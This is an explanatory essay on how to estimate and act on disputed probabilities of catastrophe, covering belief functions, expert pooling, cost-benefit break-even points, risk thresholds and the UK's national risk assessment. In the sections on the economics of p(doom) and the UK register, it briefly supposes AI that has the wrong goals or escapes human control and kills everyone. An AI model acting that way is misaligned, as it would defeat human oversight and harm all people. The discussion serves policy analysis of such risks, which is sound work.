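These results depend heavily on what the experts meant by the confidence they did not assign to a catastrophe. If the rest was ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Lohn also considers an analyst who reads the rest as support against a catastrophe but thinks each expert is only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies each expert's support for and against a catastrophe by 0.3 and counts the remaining 0.7 as ignorance.

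| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is support against a catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is support against a catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is support against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The rest is support against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

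The same two answers, 15% and 20%, therefore give a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Trusting the experts less also raises the Belief in a catastrophe, because it weakens their evidence against one.

Dempster's result of 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate. The rule treats any figure below 50% as evidence against the catastrophe, so two such figures reinforce each other. That is wrong if the experts' priors were lower than their estimates. If both started at 10% and separate pieces of evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, each has found evidence for a catastrophe. Combining that evidence by Bayes' theorem gives 28%.

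The effect grows with the number of experts. Suppose ten experts each assign 20% to a catastrophe. If they assign the other 80% to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of about one in a million, but if they assign it to ignorance, the Belief is 89%. Both results assume that each expert adds independent evidence, which is very doubtful for AI experts who read the same papers. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes a different rule for cases where independence is doubtful. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts interpret the same evidence differently. If the experts assign nothing to ignorance, this means taking the geometric mean of their odds, and the estimates of 15% and 20% combine to about 17%.

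Dempster's rule gives its strangest results when experts disagree almost completely. Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist whose criticism Lohn cites, became known for examples like this. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that an outbreak began with an infected laboratory worker and gives 1% to theft. Another is 99% sure that it came from animals and also gives 1% to theft. Theft is the only explanation that neither has ruled out, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 100%, although both investigators think it very unlikely.

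Yager's rule gives theft a Belief of only 0.01% and treats nearly everything else as ignorance, which is more sensible. But its results can depend on the order in which the analyst combines the experts. For example, suppose two experts are certain of a catastrophe and a third is certain that there will be none. If the analyst first combines two who disagree, the result is complete ignorance, and adding the remaining expert then makes the catastrophe certain. If she first combines the two who agree, adding the third results in complete ignorance. Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

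### Does Belief measure the right thing?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped to develop Bayesian networks, made a more basic criticism in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argued that Belief is the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a claim, while people usually need the probability that the claim is true. For example, an engineer with a broken circuit wants to know how likely it is that a certain part is faulty. The probability that the evidence proves the part faulty could be much smaller, and using it to decide which parts to replace could be a poor policy. Pearl does find a few uses for Belief, such as estimating how likely it is that a construction project will be forced to change its design.

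He also shows that Belief and Plausibility cannot express some simple kinds of partial knowledge. Suppose one of three companies will be the first to build a new system, and an analyst knows only that none of them has more than a 1 in 2 chance. Each company should have a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1/2. But if the first has a Plausibility of 1/2, then "the second or the third" must have a weight of 1/2. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the weights add up to 1.5, but they must add up to 1. A credal set can express this knowledge by containing every combination of probabilities in which no company exceeds 1/2.

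For a single body of evidence, the two approaches are closely related because belief is the lowest probability consistent with the evidence, as *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013) explains. For the die, the range would be 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail after an analyst combines conflicting sources. *Evidence Against Evidence Theory (?!)* (2017) similarly argues that Shafer's own probabilistic interpretation does not fit Dempster's rule.

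Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* discusses a puzzle in which Dempster's rule hides ignorance. One of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed, and each has a 1/3 chance. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will live, and the guard names B. A's chance of execution now depends on whom the guard would have named if both B and C were going to live. If he would always have named B, the chance is 1/2, and if he would always have named C, it is zero. A does not know the guard's habits, so his chance should be given as a range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule instead gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, as if A knew the guard's habits. It would give the same result if the guard had named C. A could therefore predict, before asking, that either answer would raise the figure from 1/3 to 1/2, so hearing one should not alarm him.

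Most of the researchers who debated Pearl agreed that people should not base decisions directly on Belief, and that a guide to decisions should behave more like an ordinary probability. An official who collects triplets would then still end up with a single number, which would depend on how the triplets were converted. Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the same abstract, Pearl adds that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods compete with them.

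Lohn calls probabilities and Beliefs alike "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and does not claim that his method makes these inputs reliable. He says policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' opinions about the strength of the evidence as of their probabilities. Belief might be less accurate than probability, since analysts have had less practice with it. It might be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the claim itself, as a witness's can be in court. Lohn's main aim is to make risk easier to think about and discuss.

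His extra questions can help with that even without the combination rules. If an expert says 10%, an official could ask what supports the figure, what counts against it and what is still unknown, and record the answers in words. One expert might have studied many safety tests with mixed results, while another has almost no evidence and chose 10% because it sounded cautious. The second expert should expect to change her estimate much more after the next good experiment.

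## How should policy be decided when the probability is disputed?

An official may hear from one group of forecasters that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and from another that the chance is about 3%. She can first check whether the disagreement affects her decision. If a safeguard is worth its cost at both figures, she can fund it without settling who is right.

### Finding the break-even probability

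Expected-value cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and compares the total with the cost. To apply it to safety measures, governments need to put a price on reducing the chance of death. They infer one from what people pay for products such as smoke alarms, or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million for 2025.

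Suppose a $20 billion programme would remove one hundredth of the risk of human extinction, and the American government counts only its own 340 million people. If the probability of extinction is *r*, the expected benefit is

*r* × 1/100 × 340 million × $14.2 million = *r* × $48.3 trillion

The programme breaks even when this equals $20 billion, which happens at a probability of about 0.041%, or 1 in 2,400.

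| Probability of extinction | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.5 billion | $0.02 |
| 0.041% | $20 billion | $1 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, for AI) | $183 billion | $9 |
| 3% (domain experts, for AI) | $1,450 billion | $72 |

The superforecasters' and the experts' estimates therefore support the same decision, although they differ by a factor of eight. Someone who puts the risk at 0.001% should reject the programme.

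At a probability of 0.38%, the programme lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 26,000, for $59 a head. People make choices about risks of that size all the time, and the official value of a life comes from those choices. That value therefore applies here, even though the total for all 340 million lives is $4.8 quadrillion, more than 150 times what the American economy produces in a year and more than anyone could pay.

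Timing is a more serious problem, because government analysts discount future benefits. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American regulators have used yearly rates of 3% and 7%. The forecasts cover the period to 2100, so this calculation assumes that extinction would come 37 years from now on average. At 3%, the benefit on the superforecasters' figure shrinks from $183 billion to about $61 billion, and the programme still passes. At 7%, it shrinks to $15 billion and the programme fails, but the experts' figure still gives about $118 billion, which is enough to pass. The dispute between the two groups therefore affects the decision at 7% but not at 3%.

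### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a list of measures that includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a 17% chance of one in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. They assume that the measures would lower the chance for the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Because fewer than 9 billion people are alive, a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them, so each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of 0.1 percentage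 points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% for ten years, it is worth $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass the test even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

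The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number in the calculation. The argument for it is that, across a large set of worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is a judgement about how well the measures work, and it also depends on the starting risk. If the measures remove about one-eighteenth of the risk (0.1 out of 1.85), the cautious version breaks even only if the risk is about 11% a century. The superforecasters would probably put it lower, since they gave a 9% chance by 2100 to a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity or more. On the less cautious inputs, the break-even risk is about 0.9% a century, and the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction alone would be enough.

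The case for pandemic measures can rest on past pandemics alone. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures on the list would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction. Whether they can is debatable, but the answer depends on vaccines and monitoring, and nobody has to estimate the probability of extinction to reach it.

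### Tiny probabilities and measures that backfire

Counting future generations would make the benefits far larger, but Shulman and Thornley leave them out because they think that argument "overshoots". If the analyst of the $20 billion programme counted a million future lives for every present one, the break-even probability would drop from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 2.4 billion. The same reasoning would justify much harsher measures, such as raising taxes and cutting medical care to build permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. Voters would throw out a government that did this, and Shulman and Thornley think it should spend on the far future only as much as citizens are willing to pay. That might be quite a lot, because people can think it especially bad for their own generation to be the last without wanting to prevent it at any price.

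Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. As with Weitzman's dismal theorem, the result depends on where the analyst caps the stakes.

A government that ignores risks below some probability needs a rule about which risks to group together. If the cut-off were 1 in 100,000, for example, and the government assessed each laboratory separately, it would ignore a 1 in a million risk from each of a thousand laboratories, although together they create a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

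Measures can also fail or do harm. Suppose the $20 billion programme has a 60% chance of removing a hundredth of the risk, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of adding a hundredth. On average it removes half as much risk as before, so the break-even probability doubles to 0.083%. If it is as likely to add a hundredth as to remove one, no probability of extinction can justify it. If it is more likely to do harm, a higher probability of extinction makes it a worse idea. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. Someone who agrees with them will not support those restrictions just because the risk is 10% rather than 1%. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their measures against nuclear war.

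### If the danger continues

David Thorstad, who also disputes some of Ord's figures, argues that a high level of risk can weaken the case for reducing it, even for someone who cares equally about all future generations. If the risk is high now and stays high, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century, so surviving the century is worth less than it seems.

In the simplest version of his argument, each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk, *r*. Surviving this century is worth *v* plus the value of the centuries that might follow, which adds up to *v*/*r*. A measure that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Its value is therefore

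*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Removing a hundredth of it is worth a hundredth of the value of one century, whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000. Removing all of it is worth the value of one century, which is a great deal but far from astronomical.

The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. Ord thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period that could end if people learn to manage their technology. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century would then give humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries, and removing a hundredth of this century's risk would be worth nearly 17 centuries, about 1,700 times as much as before. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect such a large and lasting fall.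 But someone who gives it only a 10% chance should still value that reduction at about 1.7 centuries. The reply is weak only if that chance is so small that the case depends on a tiny probability of a vast future.

Lasting measures are also worth more than temporary ones. If the risk is 1 in 6 every century, a reform that lowers it by a hundredth in every century is worth about six times as much as one that lowers it by the same amount in a single century.

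Thorstad's argument has little effect on the case for safeguards based on the lives of people alive today. Most of them will be dead within a century whatever happens, so their benefit from a safeguard is proportional to the risk it removes.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price defends a weaker conclusion that needs less arithmetic. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way. They test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts lean the other way because their priority is to avoid convicting the innocent.

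His main example of the rule being broken is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

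Price thinks that people who dismiss existential risk from AI make a similar mistake. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for telling readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday without showing that the risk was low enough to set aside. He responds to the problem of Pascal's mugging by arguing that decision-makers should rely on experts to say which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities people give for AI are "very far from tiny". This is a fair answer for AI, where even the superforecasters' median is 1 in 260, but it would not help with a danger that experts put at one in a billion.

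He also suggests a very rough ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI, taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is hard to use because airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so this rate allows about three accidents a year, and because nobody has said what would count as one "flight" for AI.

The principle is a more convincing argument for research than for a ban. Suppose an official gives a 90% chance that the extinction risk is 0.001% and a 10% chance that it is 0.38%. Her average is 0.039%, just below the break-even point for the $20 billion programme, so she should turn it down. But if a study could establish which figure was right, there would be a 10% chance of finding that the programme had a net benefit of about $163 billion. The study would be worth up to $16 billion, or $1.6 billion if it had only a one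 in ten chance of settling the question. She should therefore pay for research into the danger while rejecting the programme on present evidence.

### Three other rules, applied to one experiment

Officials who distrust expected values can use other rules. The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would forbid almost everything, since a ban can also cause deaths. He defends a narrower version for catastrophic harm. If officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, they may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as the precaution is not too expensive and does not itself create grave dangers.

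In robust decision-making, analysts test each option in many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in nearly all of them. If an option fails badly in some futures, they try to redesign it.

Some regulators set fixed limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that, for British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours.

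The dispute over altered bird flu shows how much these rules can differ. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure for a pandemic was 1 in 10,000 for each year of laboratory work, and Fouchier's was 1 in 33 billion. Allowing for a 1% chance that Fouchier's argument is seriously flawed raises his figure to about 1 in a million. Suppose that a pandemic would kill 20 million people and that a year of the research would save 200 lives on average by improving vaccines. Suppose also that a safer design uses a weakened strain, with half the benefit and a thousandth of the risk. The benefits and the safer design are invented. The table shows the expected number of lives saved or lost.

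| Chance of a pandemic from the original design | Permit the original | Permit only the safer design | Refuse both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | −1,800 | +98 | 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | +180 | +100 | 0 |
| 1 in 33 billion | +200 | +100 | 0 |

**Cost-benefit analysis** favours the original design if the chance of a pandemic is below about 1 in 200,000. An official unsure which of the first two rows is right should choose the safer design if she thinks the critics' figure has more than about a 4% chance of being correct.

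**The strong precautionary principle** rules out both designs, because nobody can prove that even the weakened strain is harmless. Sunstein's version, which compares only worst outcomes, is harder to apply. Either design could in principle cause a pandemic, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them, although one is a thousand times safer. Refusing both could also end in a pandemic, if a natural strain appears that the research would have helped to stop, so the rule favours refusal only if officials ignore that possibility. Sunstein's version is also meant for cases where officials have no evidence about the probabilities, and here they have some.

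**Robust decision-making** picks the safer design because it is at most 100 lives worse than the best option in any row. Refusing can be 200 lives worse, and permitting the original design can be nearly 1,900 worse. This method does not avoid the dispute, because someone has to choose the rows. Without the critics' estimate, the original design would be best in every remaining row.

**The nuclear limit** gives the strangest answer. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would kill about 1 in 400 of the world's population. At the critics' figure of a 1 in 10,000 chance, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 4 million, which is "broadly acceptable", even though the experiment would kill 2,000 people in expectation. The limit was meant to protect people who live near a nuclear plant, whereas a pandemic spreads the risk over 8 billion people. At the top of the critics' range, with a 0.1% chance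 of a pandemic and 1.6 billion deaths, each person's risk is 1 in 5,000, which is unacceptable. A regulator of such research would need a limit on total deaths or on the chance of any pandemic.

### Should science go faster?

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits and dangers of science as a whole by comparing the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. The pause delays that danger by a year but also forgoes a year's progress.

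He introduces the model with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. A year of science improves the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.386%, of which 0.125% comes from higher income and 0.261% from better health. It also adds a year in which the child could die from an engineered pandemic. If the chance of that is *d*, the expected loss is 2*d*, because if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. The year of science is worth having if *d* is below half of 0.386%, or about 0.19%. The break-even point in his fuller models is between 0.13% and 0.15%.

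Clancy derives a value for *d* of about 0.002% from superforecasters' forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and about 0.04% from those of domain experts. Both are well below break-even. If engineered pandemics could kill many people but never end civilisation, science should go faster whichever group is right.

Extinction changes this because it also prevents everything that would have come later. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.00016%, and the experts' forecasts imply about 0.023%. The last column of the table gives the break-even value of the long-term future, measured in years of the current world population's welfare. If the future is worth more than that, the year of science does more harm than good.

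| Forecasts used | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Domain experts | 0.023% | 95 to 470 years |

Someone who values the future at a thousand years of present welfare should want faster science if the superforecasters are right about the risk, and a pause if the experts are. Someone who gives weight to a very small chance that humanity will settle the galaxy could want a pause either way. Clancy calculates that a one in a trillion chance of a population a billion times larger than today's, lasting for billions of years, is worth at least a million years of present welfare.

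He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, he thinks there is an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case a pause would come too late. He also sees an even chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period, since researchers moved quickly into work on AIDS and Covid-19. Multiplying the 1 in 4 chance that the experts are right by the even chances that each of these two possibilities is false gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He concludes that governments should usually speed up science and reduce biological risks as separate goals.

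He acknowledges that the 6% does not settle the matter, because the losses in those cases could be huge. Using his weights, the average extinction risk is about 0.006% a year, and 98% of that comes from the experts' figure. The break-even value of the future is then roughly 500 to 2,300 years, before allowing for his other two doubts. He prefers the superforecasters partly because the participants in both groups who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of existential risk, and partly because of track-record evidence that he admits is scant. In the tournament's first results, published after his report, the two groups were about equally accurate.

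### How much extinction risk is fast growth worth?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who decides on humanity's behalf whether to build AI that can do every kind of valuable work. The economy grows by 1.75% a year without this AI and by 30% with it. But if it is built, people hand over the important decisions to it, and there is a probability *p* that it has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once. The planner should build it only if (1 − *p*) times the welfare in the fast-growing world is greater than the welfare in the slow-growing one.

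The highest acceptable *p* depends on θ (theta), which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total welfare has an upper limit. The results below use a discount rate of 3%.

| θ | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
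| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, based on studies of how individuals behave, and conclude that the planner would avoid such AI unless it was almost completely safe. At that value, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is too high a risk to accept. But lowering θ from 1.5 to 1 multiplies the acceptable risk by about 160, far more than the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates. Growiec and Prettner admit that it is unclear whether a value estimated from individual choices applies to the survival of humanity. They also warn that the real decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

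The assumed level of present consumption matters nearly as much. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum at which life has any value in the model. With θ at 1.5, that gives them 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so further growth can add very little. If present consumption were only 100 times the minimum, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 6%, and a planner using the experts' 3% estimate would build the AI.

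They also find that, even with θ at 1, the planner would pay 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to make the AI safe and so remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They infer that the world spends much too little on AI safety. That may well be true, but the figure is for removing the whole risk, which nobody is offering to do. To set a budget, a government would need to know how much risk the next billion dollars would remove.

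### Limits on the risk from AI

Koessler and colleagues propose a way for AI companies to use fixed risk limits even though estimates of the risk are poor. A company, or preferably a regulator, would first state how much risk is too much. Analysts would then trace how an AI system could cause harm and identify the abilities that would push the risk over the limit. For day-to-day decisions, the company would test for those abilities rather than rely on a new estimate of the risk.

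For example, a regulator might limit the yearly chance that an AI system helps someone start a deadly epidemic to 1 in 10,000. If analysts concluded that a system able to guide a beginner through every step would exceed that limit, that ability would become the trigger for stronger safeguards. The probability still matters, but people argue about it once, before any product launch depends on the answer.

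Setting the limit early makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. They think regulators have the best claim to set the limits, because doing so means weighing benefits to one group against danger to another.

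A strict limit would also make the dispute between forecasters matter more than it does under cost-benefit analysis. The table below applies several of the rules to three probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. For the nuclear limit, each probability is spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100. For the planner, each is the chance of immediate extinction if someone builds the AI.

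| Rule | 0.001% | 0.38% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion programme, no discounting | Reject | Fund | Fund |
| $20 billion programme, discounted at 7% | Reject | Reject | Fund |
| British nuclear limit | Broadly acceptable | Between the two limits | Unacceptable |
| Planner with θ at 1.5 | Build | Do not build | Do not build |
| Planner with θ at 1 | Build | Build | Build |

Raising the estimate from 0.38% to 3% changes the verdict only in the second and third rows. An official deciding about the programme might therefore do better to settle the discount rate before commissioning another survey of experts. An official who has to enforce a fixed limit can't avoid the dispute over the probability this way, because 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, 3% is about 1 in 2,600, and the limit lies between them.

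## How do governments assess extreme risks now?

Before officials can apply any of these rules, someone has to list the dangers and judge how likely each is. The British government does this in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified study of the most serious risks to the country. It also produces a public version for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The newest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, but leaves out some highly sensitive subjects.

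### From a danger to a square on a grid

UK officials begin by asking experts inside and outside government which dangers could seriously harm the country. Each risk then gets a lead government department, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress report on its plans for emergencies. This is normally the department that already deals with the subject, so health officials assess pandemics.

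The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which planners call "disease X", the scenario is that up to half the population falls ill.

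For accidents and natural hazards, the department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in five years. For malicious acts it uses two years, because such threats can change much more quickly. It places the estimate in one of five bands. The last column of the table converts each band to a chance over a century, assuming that the five-year chance stays the same.

| Likelihood score | Chance over five years | Chance over a century |
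|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 4% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 4% to 18% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 18% to 64% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 64% to 99.7% |
| 5 | above 25% | above 99.7% |

Disease X scores 4, which works out at between 1% and 5.6% a year.

Impact scores also run from 1 to 5. The department considers human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment, and the most severe consequences largely determine the overall score. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, then review the assessment. The result is a square on a grid of likelihood against impact.

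The grid is easy to misread because its likelihood estimates cover different periods. A cyberattack with a 5% chance over two years has about a 2.5% chance of happening next year, while a flood with a 5% chance over five years has about a 1% chance.

The government used to revise the whole assessment at fixed intervals. Since 2025 it has updated individual risks whenever better evidence arrives, according to the Business Continuity Institute's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes and a cyberattack on the water supply, according to Defence Online (2026). Officials also raised the impact rating of a major water supply failure to 5, after finding that such a failure would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought.

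### Where AI and engineered pathogens appear

The register covers acute risks, meaning events that begin suddenly and need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, assesses 26 such risks separately. Officials don't place these risks on the grid because they consider "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective" for systemic, long-lasting problems. They use workshops and scenarios about the future instead.

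The AI chapter focuses on the most capable systems. It discusses biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, easier cyberattacks and a possible arms race between countries, and notes that these systems could help someone design a biological weapon. It does not discuss AI escaping human control, the scenario behind most of the estimates of extinction from AI.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include that scenario. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, did not commit to including it. He replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes loss of control (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A House of Lords Library briefing describes both the likelihood and the impact of such an event as uncertain.

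Government scientists have also tried to plan for AI without estimating probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers several possible futures to test their plans against. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarises them. In the mildest, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. At the other extreme, rapid progress brings strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks".

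The risk from engineered pathogens is split across several entries. The disease X scenario covers a pandemic from any unknown pathogen, and the register also has entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* described two biological scenarios, a small targeted release and a widespread one with potentially catastrophic effects. The chronic analysis adds a chapter on engineering biology, which warns that cheaper tools, openly shared resources and language models have made misuse easier. To estimate the total risk, a planner would have to combine all these entries, but the chronic one has no likelihood estimate.

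Official statements that give a likelihood in words rather than numbers can be even harder to use. In 2021 the government warned that a successful terrorist attack of this kind was likely by 2030, according to the Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry. A small release of a toxic chemical would count as such an attack, so the warning is almost no help in estimating the chance of a deliberate pandemic.

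Calling AI a chronic risk makes sense for harms that build up over years, such as unemployment or mistrust of the news, but much less sense for a sudden loss of control. The government partly allows for this by requiring departments to show how chronic risks affect acute ones. If AI makes biological attacks more likely, for example, officials can raise the score for such attacks, but they can't do this for a disaster that doesn't already have an entry.

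### What the critics found

*Risk management in the UK* (2020), by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, found that the British system tended to leave out risks with very uncertain probabilities and gave too much weight to recent events. Volcanic ash is an example of both. Britain's risk register did not include it until 2012, two years after an Icelandic eruption closed much of Europe's airspace. Iceland's volcanoes had been erupting for centuries, so the 2010 eruption mainly made the risk easier to remember.

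Their other, more serious example is the register's scenario for an emerging infectious disease, which before 2020 involved "up to 100 fatalities". Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. Officials had planned for a much deadlier influenza pandemic, but they had assumed that an outbreak of any other new disease would stay small, as recent ones such as SARS had in Britain. A better estimate of the likelihood would not have helped, because the mistake was in the scenario.

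Hilton and Baylon also objected that nobody outside a department checked its plans. The department that assessed a risk also prepared for it and judged whether the preparations were good enough, so a department that underestimated a danger would accept a weak plan.

A House of Lords committee reached similar conclusions in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It criticised the government's risk assessment for its secrecy, short time horizon and neglect of unlikely but very damaging events. It also thought the government paid too little attention to how one disaster can set off another. The committee wanted the government to publish more of the assessment and create an independent office for preparedness under a Government Chief Risk Officer, a post that Ord had also proposed.

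The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied on a single influenza scenario, and had thought more about coping with mass illness and death than about stopping the spread. The inquiry also found that the organisations responsible for emergencies were far too complicated, and that ministers' advisers were too rarely challenged.

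The choice of one scenario matters because different diseases need different preparations. A plan for influenza might call for stocks of antiviral drugs and extra mortuary space. These do little to slow a virus for which no drug exists, but mass testing and quarantine might slow it. Planning for a more severe influenza pandemic would only have led officials to buy more of the same things. Some other countries already assess a range of scenarios for each risk.

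The inquiry therefore recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. Its ten recommendations also included a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, regular use of "red teams" (outsiders who look for weaknesses in a plan) and an independent body, set up by law, to examine the country's preparedness.

### What the government has changed

In July 2025, the government set out its reforms in a Resilience Action Plan, and the Cabinet Office reported on progress a year later. The table compares the main criticisms with what had happened by mid-2026.

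| Criticism | Change by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planning relied on one scenario | Pandemic planning covers all five routes by which diseases spread. A review is considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. |
| Nobody outside checked the plans | The Cabinet Office tried out an independent review of preparedness in December 2025, and was preparing a full programme. |
| Officials rarely faced challenge | A red team examined the government's own assessment of 23 emergency capabilities for the first time. |
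| Pandemic plans went untested | Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, took place. |
| Responsibility was scattered | One ministerial committee and one Cabinet Office directorate now oversee the work. |
| Long-term risks had no place | The Chronic Risks Analysis covers 26 of them. |

The government is also doing more to account for disasters that happen together. In another answer in March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), Jarvis said officials are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update. A new computer system will help departments see the combined effects of several emergencies.

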